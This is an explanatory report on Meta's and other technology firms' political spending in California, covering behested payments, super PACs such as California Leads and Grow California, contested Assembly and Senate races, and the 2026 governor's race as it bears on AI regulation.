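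The $150,000 for the California Democratic Party was more than all 20 gifts combined. The party's account for candidates had a $49,000 limit, so at least $101,000 had to go to other purposes, such as running the party's organisation. The Democrats' majorities give Meta a reason to support the party even if the company dislikes many of their bills.

### Payments at officials' request

A behested payment is a payment that a company or person makes to a charity, nonprofit or public cause because an elected official asked for it. The money never enters the official's campaign account, and the law sets no maximum. An official may ask a company that is seeking a state contract or involved in a government proceeding. If the payment is $5,000 or more, the official must report it within 30 days, according to the FPPC's *Stipulation, Decision, and Order* in a case against Newsom.

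The donor may want to support the cause anyway, but the payment also does the official a favour, because the official can take credit for a shelter or literacy programme that the state did not have to fund. The FPPC has described such payments as "a means by which donors may seek to gain favor," in a statement quoted in Power 107's *California governor faces fine for failure to report donations*.

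Meta made 34 behested payments in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators from both parties and both houses. The average was about $37,000, six times what the company could give a legislator's campaign for one election. Google made one $10,000 payment, at the request of Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53.

Meta has given nearly $32 million in this way, more than any other donor in the FPPC's records, Herbets found. More than $26 million of that was for Covid-19 relief in 2020, so the total is a poor guide to what the company gives in an ordinary year. Herbets pointed out that California was investigating Facebook under the state's privacy law that year. The overlap is weak evidence of a bargain, because a company of Meta's size nearly always has some business before the state. This also means that officials who ask Meta for money are nearly always asking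 a company that needs something from the government.

Richard Briffault, a campaign-finance scholar at Columbia University, told Herbets that nobody would object to Meta giving $1 million for wildfire relief. But he said it would be a problem if the governor had asked for the money and then did something for the company.

#### The governor's reply

Newsom has reported more than $340 million in behested payments since he took office in 2019, about ten times as much as his predecessor, Jerry Brown. When CalMatters asked about the practice, his spokesman Izzy Gardon called the contributions transparent and said they "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making." In a later statement to Herbets, the governor's office described them as a lawful way, used by both parties, to fund work that taxpayers might otherwise have to pay for. The statement did not address conflicts of interest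 or any particular payment.

Newsom's late filings weaken the claim of transparency. The FPPC fined him $31,500 for filing 18 reports late, and it had already penalised him for an earlier set of late reports on payments worth more than $14.4 million. The 18 reports were 64 to 229 days late, according to Herbets. A report filed seven months late may reach the public only after the governor has acted on bills that affect the donor.

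Gardon also said the money went to "independent nonprofits and charities." Most recipients may fit that description, but $4.28 million went to the California Partners Project, which Newsom's wife founded. Herbets did not name Meta among the project's donors. Neither Gardon nor his critics offered evidence that could settle whether the payments influence decisions.

### The $50 million for Capitol Mall

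On 29 January 2026 Newsom announced that Meta was providing $50 million towards redeveloping three surplus state buildings on and near Capitol Mall, the avenue that leads to the state Capitol. California State University, Sacramento (Sacramento State) wants to build a downtown campus there. The payment is Meta's largest known for a public project in Sacramento and is not included in the 2025 totals.

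The announcement from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom, Sacramento State, and Meta advance major redevelopment in downtown Sacramento* (2026), emphasised affordable housing for students, but Meta's money will not pay to build it. The money goes to the state's Department of General Services and will help pay for planning approvals, the removal of hazardous materials and demolition, according to Sacramento State. The university had not published a total cost and was still drawing up its plans, which included housing, a hotel, a music venue, a school of public affairs and a centre for a new degree in AI business management.

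Paying for demolition is still valuable. State senator Angelique Ashby, the Democratic majority leader, said demolition costs had held back earlier projects in the region and that Meta's money "gives us a fighting shot," GovTech's *Sacramento State’s Downtown Campus Plan Moves Forward With Meta Funding* (2026) reported. Mark Zuckerberg said in the governor's announcement that the project would support "the next generation of leaders and innovators." The planned school would train students for public service a short walk from the Capitol.

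The governor's office did not say who proposed the contribution or call it a behested payment. Herbets's total of nearly $32 million for Meta is too small to include it, perhaps because Meta had not yet paid the money or because the state does not treat it as a payment made at Newsom's request. Gardon's reply to CalMatters was about 2025 payments to nonprofits and charities, so it does not cover this contribution to a state agency.

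The sum is two and a half times what Meta gave META California, and Newsom announced it days before Politico reported on the company's super PACs. Newsom, Ashby, an Assembly member and the city's mayor publicly thanked Meta for it. Newsom still signed strict laws on chatbots and social media that September, but nobody can know how he would have treated Meta's other concerns without the money.

### Other companies and the oil industry

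The table sets Meta's 2025 figures beside those of other companies, using the CalMatters analysis and, for Amazon, Ortiz and Johnson.

| Company or industry | Lobbying in 2025 | Other reported spending in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least $4.6 million | More than $25 million to committees, $1,245,000 at officials' request |
| Google | More than $3.5 million | $5 million to California Leads, $10,000 at an official's request |
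| Amazon | More than $1.7 million | – |
| Anthropic | More than $200,000 | – |
| OpenAI | More than $155,000 | – |
| Coinbase (cryptocurrency) | $200,000 | $155,000 to campaigns, $95,000 at officials' request |
| Oil and gas companies | Almost $34 million | $5.3 million to campaigns |

Meta's lead in lobbying was recent. In 2024 Google spent $10 million, more than twice Meta's record, to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism. OpenAI and Anthropic spent little by comparison, and Anthropic used some of its influence to support SB 53, so not all of the industry's lobbying opposed regulation. OpenAI's figure understates its activity in the state, because it later pledged $10 million to the coalition behind the chatbot measure.

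TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, less than a twentieth of what Meta spent on lobbying. Unions were much larger allies for the supporters of regulation.

CalMatters ranked technology companies level with oil and gas companies as the state's top political spenders, at about $39 million each. The comparison overstates the technology companies' activity that year, because about $29 million of their money was still in the accounts of META California and California Leads on 31 December. Oil companies had already spent most of theirs on lobbying. Without Meta's transfer to its own committee, the technology total falls to about $19 million, half that of oil and gas.

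Lobbying totals can also include spending on things other than lobbyists. Chevron reported nearly $3.9 million for April to June 2025, but most of it went to an organisation running advertisements about the state's energy policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chevron Tops California Lobbying as Oil Industry Hits Regulation* (2025). The oil industry's larger total therefore does not mean that its representatives met legislators proportionally more often than Meta's did.

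### Campaigns' payments to Meta

Campaign-finance databases also list large payments to Meta, because campaigns buy advertising on Facebook and Instagram and must report what they pay. The page *Meta Platforms Inc - Facebook* on Transparency USA, a site that compiles state filings, lists about $4.6 million from Newsom's committee for Proposition 50, the redistricting measure that voters decided in November 2025. One of the committees against the measure, No on Prop 50 - Stop Sacramento's Power Grab, paid Meta about $476,000.

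These payments are income for Meta, not donations from it, and don't show whom it supports. Tom Steyer's campaign for governor paid the company $2.6 million, nearly eight times as much as Xavier Becerra's campaign did, but Meta spent money to help Becerra.

The entries for the California Democratic Party are especially easy to confuse because the party paid Meta $147,206, almost exactly what Meta gave the party in 2025. Transparency USA's itemised list helps readers tell them apart, because it labels many of the larger payments as internet or broadcasting costs and lists the recipient's city as Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters.

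## The races for the Assembly and Senate

Meta's money reached legislative candidates mainly through California Leads, the committee it founded with Google. California Leads spent about $17 million on the 2026 legislative races, according to *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats* (Wolffe, 2026). META California's known spending went to other campaigns. It supported Xavier Becerra for governor and, according to FPPC (2026) donor lists, gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, an affordable-housing bond.

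### How California Leads works

Meta and Google each gave California Leads $5 million in 2025. Its only other donor that year was SV Angel, the venture capital firm of Ron Conway, a Democratic donor and an ally of Governor Newsom. Pleasanton Weekly reported that the committee entered the 2026 election year with more than $9.5 million still in cash.

Political operatives run the committee, including Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Newsom. California Leads said its donors would not pick candidates or shape strategy, according to a Politico story in Simple News Channel's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026).

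The promise is voluntary, since donors are allowed to run a super PAC themselves, and outsiders cannot check whether it is kept. It is plausible because Meta and Google disagree on issues such as age checks, and with hired strategists they don't have to agree on every race. The arrangement also keeps Meta at some distance from campaigns against local politicians.

But strategists who know what their donors want do not need instructions, and they will need the donors again. Click declined an interview but said in a statement after the election that California Leads was not "taking our foot off the gas for 2028." The statement appears in San Jose Inside's version of Wolffe's story, *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (Holtzclaw, 2026).

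The committee spent $17 million, several million dollars more than its first donors had given. Meta may have supplied some of the difference, but the public descriptions of the committee's funding do not prove it. Wolffe wrote that Meta and Google provided most of the money, and the FPPC names them as the top donors. Both statements would be true even if each company had given only its first $5 million, because their combined $10 million is 59 per cent of $17 million.

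Some of Meta's money may also have reached candidates through the California Medical Association's committee, which received money from Meta. The committee gave $100,000 to Sara Deen's supporters in Assembly District 66 and $75,000 to a group supporting David Penaloza in District 68. Deen's side also had $300,000 from the state's largest teachers' union and about $831,000 from dentists. A contribution linked to Meta is therefore weak evidence that a candidate opposes unions or AI regulation.

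### Grow California and the billionaire tax

California Leads often supported the same candidates as Grow California, which spent about $24 million. Most of Grow California's money came from Chris Larsen, the executive chairman of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and Tim Draper, a venture capitalist. According to Firstenberg's *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (2026), Larsen told The New York Times that he intended to give $30 million and stay involved for several elections. Firstenberg wrote for the Phoenix Project, which campaigns against wealthy donors' influence in California politics.

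Grow California's founders describe it as a "counterforce" to organised labour. "In California, the unions control Sacramento," Larsen told Politico. His stated purpose was broader than Meta's, and a candidate could receive his money without taking a position on AI. The two committees' interests still overlapped, because unions were sponsoring many of the AI bills that technology companies opposed.

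Larsen and other rich donors had a further grievance against one union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, because it had proposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of California's billionaires. The proposal reached the November ballot as Proposition 40. Larsen told Politico that he and his allies had started their committee before "this stupid, insane wealth tax," but that the tax "woke up the sleeping giant."

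By 18 November, the largest donors to committees opposing the Proposition 40 tax had given about $170 million, compared with $32 million from the largest donors on the other side. One committee, Building a Better California, supplied $158.5 million of the opposition's money, more than all outside groups together had spent on legislative races by late October. Its top donors included Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The tax helps explain why Larsen and Brin became more active, but it explains little about Meta's involvement. Meta does not appear among the largest direct donors on either side, and it had already created META California and funded California Leads in 2025.

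Other companies had their own committees. Airbnb put $17 million into its main political committees in 2025, as much as California Leads eventually spent on the legislative races. Uber had been spending millions to elect sympathetic Democrats since its fight over the employment status of its drivers. The super PAC network Leading the Future had talked about forming a California committee, but in February one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, offered no details beyond "everything is on the table." Until then, it had backed candidates in congressional races in other states.

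Johnson and Kimelman found that technology interests had supplied at least 20 per cent of the contributions to outside groups active in legislative races. Wolffe calculated that Grow California and California Leads alone accounted for 30 per cent of the spending. The two figures are compatible because many unions and business associations that spend on legislative races also raise money for other purposes, such as ballot measures. This increases total contributions and reduces the technology industry's share of them.

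### Unions and groups that favour AI safeguards

Organised labour was the main financial opponent of the technology committees. Unions of nurses, teachers, school employees and home-care workers appear repeatedly in the FPPC's lists as donors to committees supporting progressive Democrats. They also provide volunteers, whose work campaign-finance totals do not include.

Unions had plenty of money in 2026, but they put most of it into ballot measures. The California Teachers Association gave $60.5 million to the campaign for Proposition 3, which would extend an existing tax on high incomes to pay for schools and health care. By Wolffe's count, Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million across all the legislative races. The union could have matched that with its Proposition 3 money, but it evidently thought the tax mattered more to its members than a few Assembly seats.

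Groups that campaign specifically for AI safeguards had much less money. TechEquity's political arm produced an advertisement showing caricatures of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos on a mock Mount Rushmore. A committee sponsored by Encode, which advocates AI safety laws, gave $39,200 to one candidate, according to CalMatters' voter guide (2026). That is the legal maximum for a candidate for governor, and about 3 per cent of what California Leads spent to help one Assembly candidate, Mark Pulido.

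### Assembly District 67: Mark Pulido and Ada Briceño

District 67 runs from Cerritos, Artesia and Hawaiian Gardens in Los Angeles County to Buena Park, Cypress and parts of Anaheim and Fullerton in Orange County. Its Assembly member, Sharon Quirk-Silva, had reached her term limit. Four Democrats and two Republicans ran to replace her.

Ada Briceño began as the favourite among the Democrats. She was a former hotel worker, co-president of the hospitality union Unite Here Local 11 and a former head of the Orange County Democratic Party. The state party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed her, and her campaign's polling in April put her well ahead of Pulido, a Cerritos city councilman. Outsiders can't verify that polling, but Pulido's backers acted as if they also believed she was ahead.

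#### The money

The table compares the outside spending Voice of OC found in early May with the totals Hews (2026) compiled from filings through 29 May, four days before the primary.

| Spender and main funders | By early May | By 29 May |
|---|---|---|
| Grow California (Larsen and Draper) | $1.6 million for Pulido | More than $3.2 million |
| California Leads (Meta and Google) | $1.2 million for Pulido | About $1.26 million for Pulido |
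| Citizens for an Affordable California (Airbnb) | $642,000 for Pulido, $35,000 against Briceño | Nearly $1 million |
| Hotel association committees | $375,000 for Pulido, $217,000 against Briceño | Nearly $900,000 |
| Advance California (landlords and life-science companies) | $700,000 against Briceño | More than $700,000 |
| JOBSPAC (California Chamber of Commerce) | – | More than $325,000 against Briceño |
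| Uber's Innovation PAC | – | More than $264,000, mostly against Briceño |
| Hawaiian Gardens casino | $221,000 for Briceño | About $287,000 for Briceño |
| Commerce casino | – | About $261,000 for Briceño |
| Unite Here Local 11 | $50,000 for Briceño | More than $200,000 for Briceño |

California Leads had done nearly all its spending by early May. Grow California doubled its total after that, spending much of the new money on attacks. Voice of OC did not list Grow California among those who had spent against Briceño, but Firstenberg, writing after the primary, put the group's advertising against her at more than $1.4 million.

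The hotel association's spending against Briceño also rose late. Its committee opposing her had spent about $632,000 by mid-June, nearly three times its total in early May, according to Transparency USA.

Many of these groups had reasons to oppose Briceño that had nothing to do with AI. Hotels negotiate wages with her union. Landlords, Uber and chain restaurants expect labour-backed legislators to vote for laws that cost them money. Some of the restaurants' money reached the race through Working Families and Small Businesses for Mark Pulido and Working Families and Small Businesses Against Briceño, committees whose names gave voters little idea who was paying.

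Newspapers published several totals for the race, which differ because they count different things:

- Voice of OC's figure of more than $6 million in early May includes the candidates' own spending. Outside groups had spent about $4.8 million of that to help Pulido or attack Briceño.
- Hews's figure of nearly $9 million by 29 May covers all outside spending, including support for Briceño and about $325,000 against another Democrat, Ali Taj. About $8 million of it supported Pulido or opposed Briceño.
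- Wolffe's figure of $9.2 million covers only the spending for Pulido and against Briceño, from 9 April to the primary on 2 June.
- Briceño spoke of "the $10 million that was spent against me." Wolffe's $9.2 million and the $600,000 that Pulido's own campaign spent come close to that.

On a comparable basis, spending on Pulido's side rose from $4.8 million to about $8 million during May, and to $9.2 million by primary day. The two casinos and Briceño's union had spent about $750,000 on her side, roughly one-twelfth as much.

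California Leads provided about 14 per cent of the $9.2 million. When the committee was founded, Meta supplied a little less than half of its money. If that proportion still held in the spring, Meta paid for about $600,000 of the support for Pulido. Larsen's committee spent at least five times that amount.

#### The advertisements

Pulido campaigned on education, affordable housing and public safety, while Briceño called for regulating AI. The advertisements Firstenberg examined promoted Pulido's ties to the community and featured working-class supporters, but did not mention technology or AI. Firstenberg found the same pattern in California Leads' advertisements for Andrae Gonzales, a Bakersfield councilman, which included a testimonial from a union electrician.

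Firstenberg argues that the committees won partly by hiding their connection to the technology industry. Every advertisement from California Leads had to name the committee's largest donors, so a careful viewer could have seen Meta's and Google's names. But few people read the small print on a mailer, and the main text was about rent or schools. The strategists may have chosen the subjects voters cared about most, as any campaign would. Either way, voters who chose Pulido were not endorsing a position on AI, because the advertisements did not present one.

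Pulido's views on AI regulation are hard to establish. He had little record on the subject, since city councils seldom vote on the duties of AI developers, and he did not respond to requests for comment from Voice of OC or Wolffe. His backers may have learned more from private conversations or questionnaires. They may also have decided that almost any plausible Democrat would suit them better than a union leader who wanted new rules.

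#### The vote

A week after the primary, the unofficial count in the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 67* (2026) stood as follows.

| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo Morales | Republican | 27,682 | 31.8% |
| Mark Pulido | Democratic | 22,619 | 25.9% |
| Ada Briceño | Democratic | 20,327 | 23.3% |
| Ali Taj | Democratic | 6,801 | 7.8% |
| Adrian Oscar Ayub | Republican | 5,365 | 6.2% |
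| Paul Gonzales | Democratic | 4,373 | 5.0% |

Pulido led Briceño by 2,292 votes while counties were still processing ballots. The state had until 10 July to certify the result. Pulido kept second place and advanced to the November election.

Morales, a former police officer and Cypress councilman, finished first. He had spent only about $25,000 that year when Voice of OC reported on the race, and he needed little advertising because most Republican voters had settled on him. Outside groups spent more than $9 million on the contest for second place, about $105 for every vote in the 9 June count.

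The four Democrats together took 62 per cent of the vote, so whichever of them advanced from second place would start the general election with a large advantage over Morales. Pulido won the seat in November. Briceño would probably have won it too, so business groups that wanted to stop her had to do it in June.

Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido had "absolutely" advanced because of the money. Her claim is believable because she would have finished ahead of him if 1,147 of his voters had chosen her, and his side had a twelve-to-one advantage in outside spending.

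There are other possible explanations besides hers. Taj, whom Quirk-Silva had endorsed, and Gonzales together took more than 11,000 Democratic votes, almost five times the gap between Pulido and Briceño. If the Republicans had divided their votes more evenly, both Pulido and Briceño could have advanced. The result also doesn't distinguish the effect of California Leads' positive advertising from that of the attacks other committees paid for.

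### Assembly District 12: Jackie Elward and Eric Lucan

Jackie Elward won an Assembly seat north of San Francisco despite a similar campaign against her. The district includes Petaluma, San Rafael and Rohnert Park, where she was a city councillor. She immigrated from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2003 and worked as an educator and labour organiser. Her opponent in November was another Democrat, Marin County Supervisor Eric Lucan.

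A super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million to help Lucan, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). The description fits Grow California, and the accounts of the race do not connect the money to Meta or California Leads. Lucan's defeat was therefore a setback for Larsen and Draper, and only indirectly for Meta.

Elward made the spending a central issue. According to KQED's *In This North Bay Assembly Race, Big Tech and Labor Battle* (2026), she told volunteers in October that corporations were coming for workers' jobs and that they would not let "a billionaire take over what we have built." Most of the volunteers were union members, including sheet-metal workers and school support staff.

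Critics had been making the same argument since the summer. After the primary, *The sleeping giant is in your district too* (2026), a post on the local blog Davisite, argued that technology and cryptocurrency donors were looking for Democrats who would not put "guardrails on AI" or ask hard questions about data centres. The post said donors could not do this through Republicans, though California Leads also backed several Republicans.

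Elward had several advantages that Briceño lacked. Both Democrats in District 12 reached the general election, which gave her supporters five months after the primary to tell voters who was paying for Lucan's advertisements. In District 67, the contest between the leading Democrats was over by early June. Elward also had more outside help. A committee formed to support her had raised at least $1,575,000 from its largest donors by 18 November, so her side was outspent by about two and a half to one if the committee spent all it had raised.

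The two districts' voters also differ, as did the candidates. Elward's message may have appealed more to liberal voters near San Francisco than it would have in Cerritos or Cypress. Her victory shows that $4 million could not guarantee an Assembly seat, but one race is not enough to tell whether publicity, union volunteers, money or her own qualities made the difference.

### Assembly District 68: David Penaloza and Jessie Lopez

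In District 68, Santa Ana city council members David Penaloza and Jessie Lopez ran against each other, and unions came much closer to matching the other side's spending. California Leads spent more than $820,000 to support Penaloza, according to Firstenberg, while Grow California spent more than $1.1 million on advertising against Lopez and smaller sums to promote Penaloza. The $820,000 must have been independent spending, because it is far above the limit on what such a committee may give a candidate, although Firstenberg describes California Leads' money as going into candidates' "coffers."

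Penaloza's platform included affordable housing, job training and lower living costs. Lopez, a labour organiser like Briceño, called for AI regulation.

A separate business committee supported Penaloza with about $1.15 million. The California Chamber of Commerce's JOBSPAC gave $525,000 of that. California Leads gave $100,000, which Firstenberg may have included in his $820,000, and the medical association's committee gave $75,000. Another $446,000 came from a coalition whose main donors include charter schools and insurers.

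The largest outside committee supporting Lopez raised at least $2,455,000. The state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored it, and SEIU organisations gave $1.65 million, about two-thirds of the total. The committee had other progressive donors but also received $75,000 from a women's political committee whose top donors include the utility PG&E. PG&E is also a top donor to JOBSPAC, so some of its money may have gone to committees on both sides of the race.

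The known sums against Lopez or for Penaloza total about $3 million, compared with about $2.5 million for Lopez. This comparison is rough because the figures mix contributions with spending and cover different dates, but the imbalance was far smaller than in District 67.

Firstenberg wrote after the primary that Lopez had lost by fewer than 1,000 votes. But the FPPC's lists for the November election include both Lopez and Penaloza, so Lopez most likely finished a close second in June and advanced with him. Neither source gives the November winner.

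### Other contests

Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilman, won Senate District 10 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technology companies' committees and investors spent $3.41 million supporting him in the primary, according to figures Holtzclaw took from The Truth About Tech Money, a website critical of such spending. He finished ahead of two well-known rivals, the consumer advocate Anne Kepner and the San Jose councilman David Cohen. As in District 67, the spending was concentrated on the primary, when turnout is lower and several Democrats split the vote.

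In Fresno, councilwoman Annalisa Perea won an Assembly seat with support from a committee partly funded by Meta, presumably California Leads. The Business Journal identified her in its reprint of Wolffe's story, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (2026). Gonzales, the Bakersfield councilman, received more than $1.66 million in help from California Leads by Firstenberg's count, which was more than Pulido received. Grow California also supported Ayanna Davis in District 65, in southern Los Angeles County.

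Most of these candidates held local office and had no background in the technology industry. Firstenberg contrasts them with Matt Mahan, the San Jose mayor and former startup founder, whose campaign for governor drew more than $21 million in outside support but less than 4 per cent of the vote. He reasons that $1 million makes little difference in a statewide campaign but a large difference in one district. He is probably right about the arithmetic, but a popular local councillor also starts with supporters that a newcomer to statewide politics lacks.

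#### The Republicans

Besides moderate Democrats, California Leads backed three Republicans who lost in November: Senator Tony Strickland, Assembly member Greg Wallis and Ed Musgrove, a candidate for a Senate seat in San Diego County. Click would not comment on their defeats.

Brian Jones, the term-limited Republican leader in the Senate, supported Musgrove. Reform California, a conservative organisation led by Assembly member Carl DeMaio, preferred Kristie Bruce-Lane, according to LAist. California Leads backed the same candidate as Jones, whom LAist described as a moderate, which resembles its choices among Democrats.

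Wallis represented District 47. Before the primary, three union committees spent at least $292,000 to support his challenger, Leila Namvar, according to CalMatters's voter guide (2026). His defeat was part of a poor year for Republicans across the state, so it is hard to conclude much from it about California Leads.

Because Democrats hold majorities in both chambers, a company usually gains more from replacing a progressive Democrat with a moderate one than from electing a Republican. A moderate who sits on a committee that handles technology bills may also change which bills reach the floor.

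#### A costly race without technology companies

In Senate District 24, in Los Angeles County, the largest donors gave nearly $8 million to committees supporting or opposing Brian Goldsmith and John Erickson. None of these donors was a technology company. Two donors who share Goldsmith's surname gave $2 million to support him, and the Chamber of Commerce's JOBSPAC put nearly $1.8 million into opposing Erickson. Unions and trial lawyers paid for much of the support for Erickson and the attacks on Goldsmith.

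The race divided business and labour, as District 67 had, at a similar cost. Business groups and unions were evidently prepared to fight expensive contests over Democratic seats without Meta or Larsen. The new committees added a great deal of money to that older conflict in the districts they chose, and their influence can be hard to separate from that of landlords, hotels and the Chamber.

### The main races compared

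| Race | Main candidates | Outside money | Candidates' statements on technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly 67 | Mark Pulido (D), Ada Briceño (D), Paulo Morales (R) | $9.2 million for Pulido or against Briceño, including about $1.26 million from California Leads | Briceño called for AI regulation | Pulido beat Briceño in June and won the seat in November |
| Assembly 12 | Jackie Elward (D), Eric Lucan (D) | Nearly $4 million for Lucan, and at least $1.6 million raised to support Elward | Elward campaigned against billionaires' spending and threats to jobs | Elward won |
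| Assembly 68 | David Penaloza, Jessie Lopez | California Leads spent more than $820,000 for Penaloza, Grow California more than $1.1 million against Lopez, and an SEIU-sponsored committee raised $2.5 million for Lopez | Lopez called for AI regulation | Lopez fewer than 1,000 votes behind in June |
| Senate 10 | Scott Sakakihara, Anne Kepner, David Cohen | $3.41 million from technology interests for Sakakihara in the primary | – | Sakakihara won |
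| Assembly 47 | Greg Wallis (R), Leila Namvar | California Leads supported Wallis, and unions spent at least $292,000 for Namvar by 29 May | – | Wallis lost |
| Senate seat in San Diego County | Ed Musgrove (R) | California Leads supported Musgrove | – | Musgrove lost |

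## The race to succeed Governor Newsom

Term limits barred Newsom from running again in 2026, so the technology industry would lose a governor who had vetoed several of the bills it most disliked. His successor could sign similar bills, and the industry had too few allies in the Legislature to count on stopping them there. When Meta launched META California in August 2025, Reuters reported that the planned spending could make the company one of the state's top political spenders before the governor's race.

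Other states often copy California's laws, which makes the governor's office even more valuable. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that a California governor "weak on tech accountability" could save technology companies money across the country (Nguyễn, 2026, *Silicon Valley sees only one 'sane' Democrat running for governor*). However, the governor does not control enforcement. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, pointed out that the attorney general, whom voters elect separately, decides which companies to sue (StateScoop, *How do California's gubernatorial candidates stack up on AI & tech policy?*).

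Meta put nearly $1.2 million into supporting Xavier Becerra before the June primary, while many of Silicon Valley's wealthiest investors and executives backed Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose.

### Matt Mahan and his donors

Mahan, a moderate Democrat, had run Causes, an early Facebook application that helped nonprofits find supporters. He attended Harvard with Mark Zuckerberg and said Zuckerberg persuaded him to go into technology instead of law school. He entered the race in January 2026, months after most of his rivals, and few voters outside San Jose knew him.

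Matt Mahan's campaign raised nearly $13.5 million by 18 April, according to a Los Angeles Times story in the Miami Herald, *Tech leaders funding Matt Mahan's campaign for California governor*. Over the same period, the outside committee California Back to Basics raised about $22.7 million and another, Deliver for California, raised about $3.3 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave the campaign the $39,200 maximum and Deliver for California $1 million. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings also gave the campaign the maximum, and he gave Back to Basics $1 million. Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video game company Riot Games, and his wife Ashley had each given Back to Basics $510,000 by 12 February, FPPC records show.

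More large gifts followed in April, after Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman with a slim lead in the polls, left the race over sexual assault allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Billionaires Push Pick for Governor After Swalwell Scandal* (2026) reported that Hastings, the venture capitalist Michael Moritz and the property developer Rick Caruso were among those trying to revive Mahan's campaign. The campaign received only about 730 gifts under $250, compared with about 5,600 for Becerra's.

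#### His plan for AI

Mahan published a four-page technology plan on 14 May, when voting by mail had already begun. Madden (2026), in *SJ mayor pitches tech accountability plan in bid to stand out*, and the Los Angeles Times described its main proposals:

- Data centres would pay for the power, water and infrastructure they need.
- An "AI Shared Prosperity Fund" would pay for training workers.
- A person would have to oversee AI used in decisions about health care, criminal justice, jobs, housing and public benefits.
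- AI companies would pay artists for commercial use of their voice, likeness or work.
- Children aged 15 and under would need a parent's consent to join social media.

Mahan had also said in a debate that he supported taxing AI companies to fund workforce development. He and most of the other candidates opposed the one-time tax on billionaires.

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labour federation, called Mahan "a puppet of these big tech billionaires." His donors said they cared more about housing, homelessness and schools. Ruchi Sanghvi, a former Facebook engineer who gave $25,000, said his social media restrictions showed he was not doing the industry favours. Mahan said he had "spoken very little about tech" with any donor, and that the plan came from his work in San Jose.

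The plan would have cost technology companies money, and the consent rule would have applied directly to Instagram. But Mahan published it almost four weeks after the period in which he and the two committees raised nearly $40 million, so it is weak evidence of what those donors expected of him when they gave. CalMatters (2026) attributed the donors' enthusiasm to Mahan's interest in government efficiency and his opposition to new taxes, which would protect them from the Legislature's efforts to regulate technology and tax the wealthy.

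#### The result in June

Mahan was polling at 4 per cent in early May, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley spent $25 million on a California governor candidate* (2026). By late May the outside committees had spent nearly $22 million on advertisements for him, but strategists had told their backers it would take at least $45 million to make a difference. Back to Basics returned Hastings's $1 million after it failed to raise the $10 million to $15 million it wanted for the final weeks.

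Mahan finished sixth with less than 4 per cent of the vote, no better than he had polled a month earlier. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* interpreted the losses of the industry's preferred candidates as a sign of growing hostility to technology companies. Mahan's late start and lack of statewide recognition are at least as likely to explain his loss.

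### Meta's money for Becerra

Becerra, who had been California's attorney general and then President Joe Biden's health secretary, gained the most from Swalwell's departure. More than 500 of Swalwell's donors later gave to Becerra, and the California Medical Association and the state firefighters' association also switched to him.

Meta gave $950,000 to help Becerra in May, as his support was growing. Mission Local (2026) found that Meta gave another $245,000 to a pro-Becerra committee on 29 May, four days before the primary. Uber had given the same committee $1 million a week earlier. CalMatters listed Meta, Airbnb, Chevron, McDonald's and the dialysis company DaVita as funders of one of the largest groups supporting Becerra.

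That group was almost certainly Working Families for Healthy Communities, a committee sponsored by labour and community health organisations. It spent $17.2 million supporting Becerra, according to the CalMatters voter guide, and no other committee on his side spent more than $1.8 million.

Meta's two gifts total $1,195,000, which is probably the $1.2 million that The New York Times reported META California had spent on Becerra by mid-October. The voter guide also lists $478,572 in independent expenditures by META California. A gift to another committee does not normally count as an independent expenditure, so this spending was probably on top of the gifts. If so, Meta and its committee spent about $1.67 million on Becerra, a little over 8 per cent of the $20 million Meta had set aside for California. The guide does not list ATEP or California Leads among his supporters.

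The outside groups listed in the guide spent about $21.5 million in total supporting Becerra, so Meta was a substantial backer but far from the main one.

#### Why Meta may have preferred him

Meta never publicly explained its choice in detail. By late May, Becerra had a much better chance than Mahan. Meta also had reason to fear Tom Steyer, a billionaire climate activist who was competing with Becerra for Democratic votes. Steyer had spent $213 million of his own money on the campaign, and he proposed taxing large technology companies and creating an "AI Worker Protection Administration."

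Other businesses were spending far more to stop Steyer. A committee funded by the state's real estate agents, the California Chamber of Commerce, the utility PG&E and the electrical workers' union spent $32 million on advertisements against him. Meta belongs to the Chamber, but CalMatters did not name it among the committee's funders.

Steyer for Governor, a rival campaign, argued that Meta liked Becerra because he had been "absent, evasive, and ambivalent" about investigating technology companies as attorney general. The campaign cited a 2019 New York Times report about his reluctance to disclose what his office was doing. That reluctance does not show that his office wasn't investigating, and the state did investigate Facebook in 2020, while Becerra was attorney general.

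### Becerra and Hilton on technology

Becerra and Steve Hilton, a Republican endorsed by President Trump, advanced to the November election. Hilton had been a Fox News host and an adviser to the British prime minister David Cameron. The table compares the policies published on Becerra's campaign page, *Artificial Intelligence*, and in the Hilton campaign's *Keep California the AI Capital of the World*.

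| Subject | Becerra | Hilton |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | "Firm guardrails" around real harms, with industry consulted | No sweeping rules for technology that is still developing |
| Existing AI laws | Enforce them, close gaps and strengthen them over time | Enforce existing laws and close clear gaps |
| Children | Hold companies accountable for self-harm content and manipulative design | Targeted protections |
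| Automated decisions | Disclosure and human review when jobs, health or housing are at stake | Opposed a bill on liability for "algorithmic discrimination" |
| Data centres | Clean power, paid for by the operator, in return for better permitting | Faster approvals, more natural gas and nuclear power |
| Jobs | Track losses to automation and fund retraining | Better schools, vocational education and retraining |
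| Public computing | Fund CalCompute, a planned public computing resource for researchers and startups | – |
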